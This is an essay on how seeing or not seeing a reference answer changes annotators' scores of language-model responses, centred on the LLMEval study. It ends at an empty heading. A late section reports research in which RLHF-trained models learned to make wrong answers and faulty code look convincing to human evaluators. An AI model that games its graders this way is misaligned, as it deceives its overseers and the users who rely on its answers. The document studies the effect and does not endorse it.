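# Reference answers and the scores human annotators give language-model responses

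## How annotators grade answers, and what a reference answer adds

A language model is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt. Researchers evaluate language models by asking them questions and grading the responses. People called annotators do part of that grading. Some annotators see only the question and the model's response, while others also see a reference answer, which the organisers of the evaluation take as correct. A reference answer is also called a gold answer, answer key or answer hint.

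Whether annotators can see a reference answer affects the scores they give. In the most direct test, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *LLMEval*, found that annotators scored responses 9.79% higher on average when they could not see the reference answer. The effect could have gone the other way, because an annotator who knows the answer can read it into a vague response and grade too kindly. It would take a longer argument to show that the higher scores are wrong.

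### Why people grade, and how

Software can grade a response alone when the expected answer is a number or a short string. It is also far cheaper than human grading. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives rough costs per thousand items of one cent for exact matching and over $1,000 for human evaluation. Longer work still needs human graders. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on professional tasks that take an expert seven hours on average and end in a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Because such work is hard to grade automatically, professionals from the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, taking over an hour per comparison. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an experimental automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

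Researchers also have people grade samples of answers to check an automatic grader. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), master's students in science and engineering subjects graded answers to maths problems with a reference answer in front of them. Their verdicts matched those of a language model in 91% to 95% of cases, depending on the problem set.

In star scoring, the annotator rates one response at a time on a short scale. Zhang and colleagues used one to three stars on each of five criteria: accuracy, informativeness, fluency, logical coherence and harmlessness. For accuracy, one star means completely wrong, two stars partially correct and three stars completely correct. A completely wrong response can still average 2.6 stars if it gets three stars on each of the other four criteria.

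In pairwise comparison, the annotator sees two responses to the same question side by side and picks the better one or calls a tie. Zhang and colleagues added a fourth option, "both are bad". Without that option, annotators judge the responses only relative to each other, so one can win even if both are wrong.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found that annotators agreed about equally when they rated single responses and when they compared pairs. Many researchers prefer pairwise comparison because they believe annotators agree more when the task is simpler, a view that *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* repeats. In the study, 33 annotators from a graduate course rated responses from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the same responses in pairs. Weighted kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is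 perfect agreement, was .48 for the ratings and .43 for the comparisons. A person's ratings implied the same verdict as that person's direct choice only 60% of the time, so a finding about star scores may not carry over to pairwise comparison.

### Reference answers and other standards

An annotator with a reference answer compares two texts, which takes some judgement about wording and completeness but doesn't require knowing the answer beforehand. In *CLEV* (2025), annotators receive the question, one or more reference answers and the response, and enter 1 if the response means the same as a reference and 0 if it does not. Under the guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024), annotators mark responses as a teacher marks an exam. If the reference is "December 20", then "December" fails, while "December 20, in Paris" passes provided the addition is not false. In *HREF* (2024), by contrast,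 the researchers had a human-written response for each instruction but deliberately withheld it from the annotators, who saw the instruction and two model responses and spent about three minutes on each pair.

A scoring rubric is a list of requirements, each of which a response meets or fails, usually with points attached. For *PRBench* (2025), experts in finance and law wrote true-or-false criteria and gave the essential ones a weight of 8 to 10. A rubric can contain reference answers, although a criterion such as "explains the steps clearly" does not. In the rubric-writing guidelines of *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), "Mentions the capital city of Canada" is a bad criterion and "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" is a good one, because an annotator can apply the second without looking anything up.

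A source document is the material a response is supposed to be based on. The ten annotators in *SCORE* (2026) saw each response next to the five retrieved sources behind it. In the document-based part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a response counts as accurate only if the supplied text supports every claim that needs support. The grader must find the right passage and reason from it, and a response that repeats an error in the document passes. Despite their name, the "reference files" that Patwardhan and colleagues supplied are inputs to the task and contain no finished answer.

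Program tests run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected outputs. *VeriContest* (2026) has an average of 246 tests per problem, with expected outputs from a program that the researchers had already verified as correct. Tests catch only the errors that their inputs trigger. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark on which pass rates dropped 15% with 80 times as many tests. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), a manual inspection of 212 code changes found model-written code that passed the project's own tests but was wrong.

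### Which questions can have a reference answer

A question can have a reference answer if competent people researching it independently will reach the same answer, apart from wording. Many factual questions meet this condition only after careful drafting. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of 4,326 questions, each with a "single, indisputable answer". Question writers could not ask where two people met, because a city and a law firm would both be right, so they had to ask "which city" or "which company". A second person then answered every question without seeing the first answer, and the researchers kept only the questions on which the two answers matched. After a third person answered a sample of 1,000, the researchers estimated that about 3% of the questions were still faulty, mostly because the question was ambiguous,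 reputable sources conflicted or more than one answer was correct.

Correct solutions to a mathematics problem reach the same answer even when they take different routes. Many different programs can solve the same coding problem, but the problem determines which outputs are acceptable for a given input. The reference can then be those outputs, or a sample solution that the annotator uses as a guide.

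Nothing comparable settles whether a poem is good. An evaluator could compare the response with an admired poem, but a response that differed from it in every line might be just as good or better. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) say that open-ended narratives "lack ground truths", so they use readers' preferences between pairs of stories. For the same reason, *R2-Write* (2026) uses rubrics for open-ended writing, and *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) tests particular narrative properties.

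Many tasks are less clear-cut than a sum but less open-ended than a poem. A doctor's reply to a patient can be plainly wrong, but several different replies may be appropriate, so *MedRealMM* (2026) uses the original doctor's reply only as a starting point for a rubric. *FrontierScience* (2026) includes both olympiad problems, whose answers are a number, an expression or a short phrase, and research problems, which are graded on a ten-point rubric where seven points count as success.

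Zhang and colleagues made a similar distinction. Their first question set covered 17 kinds of task, including poetry, role-playing and story generation, and they supplied reference answers for the factual, coding and mathematical questions. Their finding about hidden answers thus concerns questions with a determinate answer.

### A worked example

An item costs 80 yuan. The shop takes 20% off and then adds 10% tax to the reduced price. The discount brings the price to 64 yuan and the tax adds 6.4, so the customer pays 70.4 yuan. Suppose a model responds, in fluent and confident prose, that a 20% discount and a 10% tax make a net reduction of 10%, so the customer pays 72 yuan.

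The mistake is to add percentages that apply to different amounts. *When Two Plus Two Is Not Equal to Four* (Chen and Rao, 2007) shows that successive changes *a* and *b* produce a net change of *a* + *b* + *ab*, so the simple sum is off by −*ab*. Here *a* is −0.20 and *b* is 0.10, so the error is 0.02 of the original price, or 1.6 yuan.

It is also an easy mistake to make. When Chen and Rao gave 255 students multiple-choice problems of this type, 59% added the percentages and 26% chose the correct answer. In another experiment, offering $2 for a correct answer cut the share who added the percentages from 44% to 26%. These students were solving problems rather than grading responses, but the wrong total was among their options, so they saw it already worked out, much as an annotator sees "72" in a finished response.

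An annotator without the reference answer may follow the reasoning, find nothing odd in it and move on. With "70.4" on the screen, the same annotator sees at once that the figures differ and goes back to look for the error. The scores might then look like this (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| Criterion | "70.4" hidden | "70.4" in view |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 1 |
| Informativeness | 3 | 2 |
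| Logical coherence | 3 | 2 |
| Fluency | 3 | 3 |
| Harmlessness | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Informativeness falls along with accuracy because Zhang and colleagues' scale requires information to be "correct and sufficient" for three stars. An annotator who could work out the price unaided would give the lower scores with or without the reference answer, which would only save them the calculation.

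The same can happen in a pairwise comparison. If a second response consists only of "70.4 yuan", an annotator without the reference may well prefer the fuller explanation that ends in 72.

A rubric would catch the error if one criterion gave the final price. With a table of tax rates as the source document, the annotator would still have to calculate the price. If the model had written a small program that adds the percentages, a test with a tax rate of zero would miss the error, because the right and wrong methods would both give 64 yuan.

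### Score shift and inflation

The score shift is the average score annotators give without the reference answer minus the average score they give the same responses with it. In the table, the shift is 0.8 stars overall and 2 stars for accuracy. Inflation is how far a score exceeds what the response's correctness warrants. The response in the table is completely wrong and warrants one star for accuracy, so the accuracy score given without the reference answer is inflated by 2 stars, and the one given with it is not inflated.

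Here the score shift equals the inflation, but the two can differ. Suppose the question writer had made the same mistake and entered 72 as the reference answer, and the model had correctly answered 70.4. A careful annotator without the reference would give three stars for accuracy, while one who trusts the reference would give one. The score shift is again 2 stars, but the unaided score is not inflated, because the error is entirely in the score given with the reference.

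When the verdict is simply right or wrong, the two possible errors have names. A false acceptance is a wrong response that the annotator grades as correct, like the 72 that passed. A false rejection is a correct response that the annotator grades as wrong, like the 70.4 marked against a faulty key. (Sensitivity is the share of correct responses that an annotator passes, and specificity the share of wrong ones that the annotator fails.)

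Agreement between annotators measures reliability, which is whether repeated gradings match one another. It does not measure validity, which is whether they match the truth. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people graded 400 short answers against reference answers and reached a kappa of 0.95. Their agreement was lowest, at 0.85, on a question set where the references seem to have been ambiguous. Two people who grade against the same reference answers will usually agree, and they would agree as closely if those answers were wrong.

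### The argument in three premises

The claim under examination is that unaided grading overstates how often models are correct. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Annotators give the same responses higher scores when they do not see the reference answer.
2. The absence of the reference answer causes the difference.
3. The scores that annotators give with the reference answer are nearer the truth.

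*U* is the average score without the reference, *R* is the average with it, and *T* is the average that the responses deserve. If *U* is higher than *R*, and *R* is nearer to *T* than *U* is, then *T* lies below the midpoint between *U* and *R*, so *U* is too high by more than half of the score shift. In the example, where the shift is 0.8 stars, the inflation would have to exceed 0.4 stars. This conclusion depends on *R* being nearer to *T*, which is not the case with the faulty key. It can also fail to be the case for other reasons, such as anchoring, where an answer already seen pulls a later judgement towards it.

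This calculation does not require the causal premise, but the premise affects what one can conclude about other evaluations. If the annotators without the reference were more lenient, or graded easier questions, their scores might still be too high. However, showing them the reference answers would not fix the problem, and there would be no reason to expect the same inflation wherever annotators work without reference answers.

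## The Fudan experiment in which scores were higher without reference answers

The evidence for the first two premises comes from one paragraph and one chart in *LLMEval*. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, released the paper in December 2023 and presented it at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2024. They studied which criteria evaluators should use, which kind of annotator they should hire, whether annotators should rate responses singly or in pairs, and how to turn the results into a ranking. Their 2,186 participants produced 243,337 annotations. The comparison between grading with and without reference answers is the eighth of the paper's ten findings.

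### Questions, models and annotators

Twenty college students each contributed 15 to 25 questions, for a total of 453 in Chinese. To make the annotators' work easier, the researchers supplied reference answers for three of the 17 question types. These were factual questions (19.4% of the set, the largest share of any type), coding (7.5%) and mathematics (5.3%). Together they come to about 146 questions, or a third of the total.

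The project team, LLMEval (2023), explains in notes on a second round of testing that it chose first-round questions most users could evaluate, because it wanted the public to take part. If leaving out reference answers did raise the scores, it did so on questions that lay people were supposed to be able to grade.

Between 1 and 8 May 2023, the researchers asked 12 models every question, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Chinese models such as Xunfei-Xinghuo and ChatGLM-6B. They opened a new conversation each time and kept only the first response, which produced 5,436 responses. Three onsite annotators rated each response with stars on the five criteria, while other annotators, recruited online, compared the responses in pairs.

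The onsite annotators did not know which model had written a response. They received a small cash payment, and the researchers told them in advance that they would lose part of it if their scores agreed poorly with other people's. An annotator who expected others to follow the reference answer therefore had a financial reason to follow it too, even when it looked doubtful.

### The additional run

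Zhang and colleagues carried out additional annotation to see how reference answers affected the scores. Scores rose by an average of 9.79% without reference answers, and the researchers concluded that reference answers "greatly assist annotators in identifying factual errors".

A sample response that LLMEval published from the second round shows how this could happen. A model was asked for the equation for producing chlorine industrially. It replied that manufacturers dissolve hydrogen chloride gas in water, and gave the reaction as HCl + NaOH → NaCl + H₂O + Cl⁻. This equation does not balance and produces no chlorine gas. Industry makes most of its chlorine by passing a current through salt water (2NaCl + 2H₂O → 2NaOH + H₂ + Cl₂). An annotator who has forgotten their school chemistry could easily mark the model's equation correct if they didn't have the right one to compare it with.

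The researchers' conclusion nevertheless goes further than their result. Lower scores with the reference answer could mean that annotators caught more errors, or that they trusted faulty reference answers. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an independent check of whether the responses whose scores fell were wrong. Zhang and colleagues report no such check. Their measure of an annotator's accuracy could not replace this check, because it compares the annotator's score with the average of other scores.

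### What the chart contains

The chart gives average scores with and without reference answers for nine types of task: reasoning, coding, translation, comprehension, mathematics, summary, factual questions, classification and poetry. This is surprising because Zhang and colleagues mention reference answers for only three of these types in describing their method. They do not explain how an annotator could have had a reference answer for a poem.

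Some questions in the other six types may have had a determinate answer, such as a poetry question that asked for the next line of a classical poem. The researchers may also have written more reference answers for the additional run. Or perhaps the annotators had no reference answers for the poems in either condition. The poetry scores would then be a useful control, because any difference between the two conditions would have to come from something other than the reference answers. The finding may therefore not be limited to questions with a determinate answer, although the description of the method suggests that it is.

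The chart's vertical axis runs from 8 to 18. Each criterion has a maximum of three stars, so the chart must show the total over the five criteria, which can range from 5 to 15. The 9.79% is therefore probably a rise in this total. The researchers attribute the rise to factual errors, which belong mainly under accuracy, but they don't report results for each criterion separately.

The chart also makes the differences look larger than they are, because its axis starts at 8. If the average total were 12 stars with the reference answer and 9.79% higher, or about 13.2, without it, the second value would appear 29% higher than the first when measured from the bottom of the chart. Readers can't work out the exact averages from the numbers printed on the chart.

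The project's public data do not appear to include them either. LLMEval lists five datasets on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. The one for the first round has about 5,430 rows, which is consistent with one row per response. There is no separate dataset for the run without reference answers. Zhang and colleagues do not mention the finding in a later summary of the paper's conclusions.

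### Whether the scores rose

The reported average supports the first premise, but Zhang and colleagues do not state how many responses or annotators the additional run involved. It involved about 1,750 responses if it covered every question of the three types with reference answers, or about 3,100 if it covered every question of the nine types in the chart. It could also have covered only a small sample of either set.

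The number of separate responses matters because small samples can produce sizeable differences in average scores by chance. Suppose that accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 stars and that hiding the reference answer has no effect on them. With 100 separate responses in each condition, the standard error of the difference between the averages would be 0.11 stars, so a difference of 0.2 stars would be less than two standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence of an effect. With 1,750 responses in each condition, the standard error would be 0.03 stars, and chance would be a very poor explanation for the same difference.

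Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats every score as independent. Twelve responses answer the same question, so a confusing question affects the scores of all twelve. Each annotator also scores many responses with the same strictness. If one person had graded with the reference answers and another without, even a thousand responses would not show whether the reference answers or the people caused the difference in scores.

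Zhang and colleagues report no standard error, confidence interval or significance test for this finding. They also do not explicitly state that the annotators scored the same responses in both conditions, although the comparison would make little sense otherwise. They describe the second question set inconsistently, writing in one passage that it had equal numbers of objective and subjective questions in each subject, and in another that it had 25 to 30 objective and 10 to 15 subjective ones.

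The main run produced over 16,000 sets of star scores, three for each response. Researchers working on that scale would probably not base a numbered finding on a few dozen scores, but this is a guess about how they worked. The first premise is likely to be true of this experiment. The exact value of 9.79% is much less certain, and nobody has shown that it is precise to two decimal places.

### Whether the missing reference answer caused the rise

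The second premise depends on how the researchers assigned responses and annotators to the two conditions. In their general description of the project, Zhang and colleagues write that they assigned tasks to users at random. If they also chose at random which annotators would see the reference answers, the two groups would differ only by chance, and a reliable difference in scores would be good evidence that the reference answers caused it. But that description does not mention the additional run, and assigning tasks to people at random does not mean that people were assigned to conditions at random.

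The researchers may have taken the scores with reference answers from the main run and collected only the scores without them afterwards, which would fit the word "additional". The two sets of scores could then differ for reasons other than the reference answers. The later annotators might have been more lenient, or the researchers might have recruited them differently. Recruitment mattered in the project's own results, where members of the public who graded on the website were less consistent than the onsite annotators.

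Scores could also have risen in the second round of grading if the researchers had picked responses that scored low in the first. Some of those responses would have scored low only because they happened to get a strict annotator, and a new annotator would tend to score them higher with or without a reference answer. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Nothing in the paper suggests that the researchers did this, but they do not describe how they chose the responses.

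The researchers may instead have asked the same people to score the same responses twice. This would remove differences in strictness between people, but the order of the two rounds could then affect the scores. Annotators who saw the reference answer first might remember it when scoring without it. Those who scored without it first might stick to their earlier scores to be consistent. Both effects would shrink the measured shift, so the true shift would be larger than 9.79%. If everyone worked in the same order, practice and tiredness could also change the scores.

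A better experiment could be small and inexpensive. Each annotator would grade a random half of the responses with the reference answer and the other half without it, and no annotator would see the same question in both conditions. Differences between annotators and between responses would then cancel out on average.

For now, the reference answer is the most plausible cause, since it is the only thing the researchers say they varied and there is an obvious way it could lower scores. The evidence that it caused the difference in average scores is still weaker than the evidence that the difference exists, because the researchers observed the difference, but its cause has to be inferred from a design they do not describe.

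### How large a rise of 9.79% is

Zhang and colleagues do not say what the 9.79% is a percentage of. It could be relative to the average score with the reference answer or a share of the scale, and it could refer to accuracy or to the total over the five criteria. The table gives results for four readings. These results are not in the paper but are calculated from its average accuracy, about 2.24 stars over the 12 models, and from the scale itself. The total of 12 stars in the third row is an assumption.

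| Reading of 9.79% | Calculation | Resulting rise |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to average accuracy of 2.24 stars | 0.0979 × 2.24 | 0.22 stars for accuracy |
| Share of the two-star range from 1 to 3 | 0.0979 × 2 | 0.20 stars for accuracy |
| Relative to an average total of 12 stars | 0.0979 × 12 | 1.17 stars in total, or 0.23 per criterion |
| Share of the ten-star range from 5 to 15 | 0.0979 × 10 | 0.98 stars in total, or 0.20 per criterion |

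Expressing the rise as a relative increase or as a share of the scale makes little difference here, but the relative figure depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. If the stars had run from 0 to 2 instead of 1 to 3, average accuracy would have been 1.24, and the same rise of 0.22 stars would have been an increase of 18%.

Whether all five criteria rise together matters more. The models already did well on harmlessness, and a reference answer gives annotators little reason to change a score for grammar. If the whole rise of 1.17 stars came from accuracy, informativeness and logical coherence, each would rise by an average of 0.39 stars, almost twice the rise in the first row. The whole rise could not come from accuracy alone if average accuracy with the reference answer were 2.24, because adding 1.17 would exceed the maximum of three stars.

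A rise of about 0.2 stars is substantial for this project. It is more than twice the 0.093-star gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on accuracy, and about a quarter of the 0.776-star gap between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked models.

These comparisons have a weakness because the published averages pool all 17 types of task, and most of the 453 questions belong to types for which the researchers describe no reference answers. The averages also include some of the largest differences between models. On conversation tasks, where there is usually no answer to look up, the best model, GPT-4, beat the weak ChatYuan-Large by 1.125 stars.

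LLMEval reported its second round separately for objective and subjective questions, which shows roughly how far such averages can differ. Across the 20 models, annotators awarded on average 61% of the available points for correctness on objective questions and 67% for accuracy on subjective ones. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 0.218 points out of three on objective correctness. If reference answers had the same relative effect there, 9.79% of the average correctness score would be 0.18 points, slightly less than that lead. Comparing the effect with the 0.093-star gap may therefore make it look more important than it would be on factual questions alone.

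Pooling the questions also makes the effect look smaller. If hiding the reference answers raised accuracy scores by 0.22 stars on a third of the questions and changed nothing on the others, the published average would rise by only 0.07 stars.

### The ceiling

No score can exceed three stars, which limits how evenly the rise could have been spread. GPT-4 averaged 2.833 stars over all criteria. A rise of 9.79% would take it to 3.11, and adding 9.79% of the two-star range would take it to 3.03, both above the maximum. GPT-4 could gain at most 0.167 stars, or 5.9%, and no model that averages above 2.73 stars could gain the full 9.79%.

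The pooled averages must again be treated with caution, because GPT-4 may have scored below 2.73 on the questions in the additional run, which would leave enough room for the full rise. Even then, the rise could not have been the same for every response, because a response that already had three stars on all five criteria could not score higher without the reference answer. At least 16% of the scores for GPT-4's responses were perfect in this way. Its average total was about 14.2 out of 15, so annotators took off 0.83 stars on average, and every imperfect score is at least one whole star below the maximum.

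Some responses must therefore have risen by more than the average of 9.79%. If half of the responses could not gain anything, for example, the other half would have to gain twice the average. Good models have more responses at the ceiling than poor ones, so if the effect comes from errors that annotators miss, hiding the reference answer should narrow the gap between good and poor models. Zhang and colleagues give no results by model for the additional run, so readers cannot check this from the paper.

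### Newer models and the group's later grading

The models date from the spring of 2023, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on everyday questions, which limits how much a reference answer can change their scores. Suppose that a share *w* of the responses is wrong, and that without the reference answer annotators give three stars instead of one to a further share *m* of these. If the scores of correct responses stay the same, the average accuracy score rises by 2*wm* stars.

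Scores would rise by 0.22 stars if half of the responses were wrong and annotators without the reference answer missed an extra 22% of the errors. If a newer model got only 5% of the same questions wrong, the remaining errors could be harder to notice, and annotators might well miss a larger share of them. But the rise could not exceed 0.10 stars, even if they missed every error that they would have caught with the reference answer.

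Models still make many errors on harder questions. LLMEval's *Comprehensive Evaluation for Large Language Models* describes a set of difficult logic problems from 2026 on which the best of 14 models answered only 37.5% of the items correctly. Annotators scoring those answers without a reference would see many wrong responses that they could mistake for correct ones. The 9.79% from 2023 is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect today, which could be larger or smaller.

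The Fudan group has since moved most of its grading to software. In the second round, in June and July 2023, it still used onsite annotators alongside GPT-4. Objective questions carried three points for a correct answer and two for a correct explanation, so the two were scored separately, which matters because a fluent but wrong response can lead a grader to confuse them. For later medical questions, experts wrote checklists for an automated grader. For the logic problems, the group checked the answers with Z3, a program that determines whether logical statements can be true together.

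Its largest project is LLMEval-Fair, which the group presented at the 2026 ACL conference on computational linguistics. According to LLMEval's *Papers*, the project draws on 220,000 graduate-level questions in 13 academic disciplines and has covered nearly 60 models over 30 months. For each evaluation, it selects questions that the models have not seen. A calibrated LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' responses, scores the answers and agrees with human experts 90% of the time.

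This is more reassuring if the experts had sound reference answers, which would make their grades a demanding standard. If they graded from memory and accepted some wrong responses, a judge that accepted the same ones would still count as agreeing with them.

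## Why annotators without a reference accept wrong answers

The Fudan experiment cannot establish the third premise, that annotators' scores are nearer the truth when they have the reference answer. Other researchers, however, have asked people to grade responses whose correctness the researchers already knew. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that people accepted between 30% and 70% of wrong outputs, depending on the task and the model. These people had a reason to be careful, since in the reading task they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

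### What an unaided annotator has to do

To grade a factual response, an annotator must remember the fact or look it up. Looking it up means finding a source, deciding whether to trust it and locating the relevant passage. A single paragraph can contain ten claims that each need to be checked this way.

To grade a calculation, the annotator has to redo it independently. Following the model's steps is quicker but riskier, as in the example of the discount and the tax.

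An annotator checking a program must either trace the code line by line or run it. Running it helps only if the annotator chooses inputs that expose the error and knows what the output should be. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that people wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. The problems came from a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem.

Annotators who check only some of a response's claims will mostly err by accepting wrong responses. Suppose a response makes ten claims, one of which is false, and the annotator checks three of them at random. The annotator has a 70% chance of missing the false claim and passing the response. If all ten claims are true, an annotator whose checks are accurate will find nothing wrong and correctly pass the response, however few claims they check.

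This reasoning assumes that annotators accept any answer they have not found to be wrong. Annotators who rejected every answer they could not confirm would instead reject some correct ones. But evaluators commonly ask annotators to mark errors, so a wrong answer passes when the annotator does not find the error.

### Length, tone and plausibility

An annotator who does not check a response still has to score it, and the most readily available evidence is how it is written. Good writing can be a sign of knowledge in a person, but it is a much weaker sign in a language model, which can write fluently whether or not it has the right answer.

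*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge answers from the accompanying explanations. Each of 301 people in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Some questions were multiple-choice, from high school to professional exam level, and others were short-answer trivia. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o) had answered between 50% and 63% of the questions correctly.

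The researchers then calculated how often a participant gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would do this 50% of the time, and participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations did it 59% to 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, did it 75% to 78% of the time. Those probabilities therefore contained some information about which answers were likely to be wrong that the explanations did not convey.

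In a further experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were correct. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The trivia questions also allow a rough comparison with grading against a reference. The researchers had a language model compare 336 of the answers with reference answers, and they had people score the same answers, presumably with the references in view. The model and the people agreed on 97% of the questions. Both could have been wrong on some of these, and agreement is a different measure from the one used for the participants. But the participants could barely tell the answers apart, so the graders' close agreement was probably due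 mostly to the references.

A confident tone has a similar effect to length. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) then marked the errors in each response, and the researchers marked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rate.

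Crowd workers marked factual errors in 4.3% of the responses generated without any instruction about style, and the researchers marked them in 20.3%. The figures were 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious responses, and 2.2% and 24.6% for the most authoritative ones. Crowd workers thus found the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. Even if every error the crowd workers marked in those responses was real, they found only about one in eleven of the errors there.

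The exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern. The researchers checked 300 responses in five styles, about 60 per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three responses. They also knew what they expected to find. The procedure they describe takes the majority verdict of four annotators, so it misses errors that only one of them notices. If each annotator independently noticed a fifth of the errors, the majority verdicts would count only about a tenth of the errors.

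The annotators also had little time. They earned 60 pence per pair of responses, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical annotator must have spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error. That is about 12 seconds per kind of error in each response, which is rarely enough to look anything up.

Responses can also seem plausible because they cite evidence. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people using language models as sources of knowledge, concludes that fluent language and citations strongly shape human evaluation and can mask factual errors. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a model answered a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. It wrongly claimed that publishers would gain funds, and cited invented statistics about billions of dollars in benefits to the British and American economies. The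 evaluator agreed because of the statistics, although benefits to a national economy would not show that publishers gain funds.

People make similar mistakes about their own answers. The review *Monitoring and regulation of learning in medical education* describes an experiment by Dunlosky, Hartwig, Rawson and Lipko in which students read science texts, recalled the definitions of key terms and judged how well they had done. The students were substantially overconfident and tended to credit themselves for recalling any definition, whatever its quality. The review suggests external feedback as a remedy. Showing students the correct definition for comparison would be one form of it. The parallel is imperfect, because students have a personal interest in their answers that annotators don't have in a model's.

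### Planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) controlled the errors in the answers by planting them. They took 40 questions that need no specialist knowledge, such as how best to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors and others contained spelling or grammar mistakes. The versions came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. The researchers checked by hand that the answers contained the intended errors.

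The minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. The major ones included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress and to practise "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Annotators compared the versions in pairs and could declare a tie. The 377 crowd workers judged all 5,280 comparisons, and 20 people the researchers call experts judged 200 of them. These experts held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but did not specialize in the subjects of the questions.

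Wu and Aji report the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess that predicts a game's result from the difference between two ratings. A version rated *d* points above another has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) against it, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. The table applies this formula to the published ratings to give the long correct answer's expected score against other versions.

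| Version compared with the long correct answer | Correct answer's expected score, crowd workers | Correct answer's expected score, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long, one minor error | 52% | 54% |
| Long, several minor errors | 58% | 69% |
| Long, several major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Short, correct | 67% | 68% |

Crowd workers penalised a correct answer for being short more than they penalised a long answer for several major errors. The experts reacted strongly to major errors but barely to a single minor one. The experts' ratings are less precise because each version appeared in only a few dozen of their comparisons.

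The annotators were choosing the better answer overall, so they might have noticed the errors and still preferred the more detailed answer. Wu and Aji tested this by collecting separate verdicts on accuracy. Even then, crowd workers rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with several major errors 955, almost a tie.

This supports the third premise less than it seems to. Readers don't need a reference answer to doubt that ten cups of coffee a day will relieve stress, so workers who accepted such advice were probably not reading closely, and they might not have read a reference answer closely either. The experts' result for a single minor error is more relevant, because a careful reader can easily miss a wrong number or an invented name with nothing to compare it with.

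### Responses that models learned to make convincing

Wu and Aji did not design their planted errors to persuade anyone. Wen and colleagues studied a process that can make errors more persuasive without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's responses, train a second model to predict those ratings, and train the first model to produce responses with high predicted ratings. If people give high ratings to responses that merely look correct, the first model can learn to make its responses look correct.

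The researchers compared small models before and after this kind of training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. They took the correct reading answers from people who had worked without a time limit, and they counted a program as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests.

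| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | All verdicts that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after the training, although the models were barely more accurate. In the first row, evaluators were then wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

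The annotators tried at least as hard after the training as before it. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes in both cases. With the programs, they spent slightly longer after the training (558 seconds on average instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The time limit was too short for evaluators to read a typical passage in full. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word pieces that language models process), or roughly 3,700 English words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute. Evaluators therefore had to search the passage for evidence, and the model's argument was an obvious guide to where to look.

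The programming result partly follows from the design. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Training a model this way naturally leads it to write programs that mislead people who use simple tests. The reward was still a reasonable stand-in for human ratings, because it correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

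All of these results come from older models. Wen and colleagues used models with seven billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, and Wu and Aji used answers from the GPT-4 of 2023. How convincing a newer model's mistakes are probably depends on its training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correctness itself, its wrong outputs misled people far less often, so developers who reward verified answers may produce models whose mistakes are easier to notice than those in the table.

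### False acceptance and false rejection

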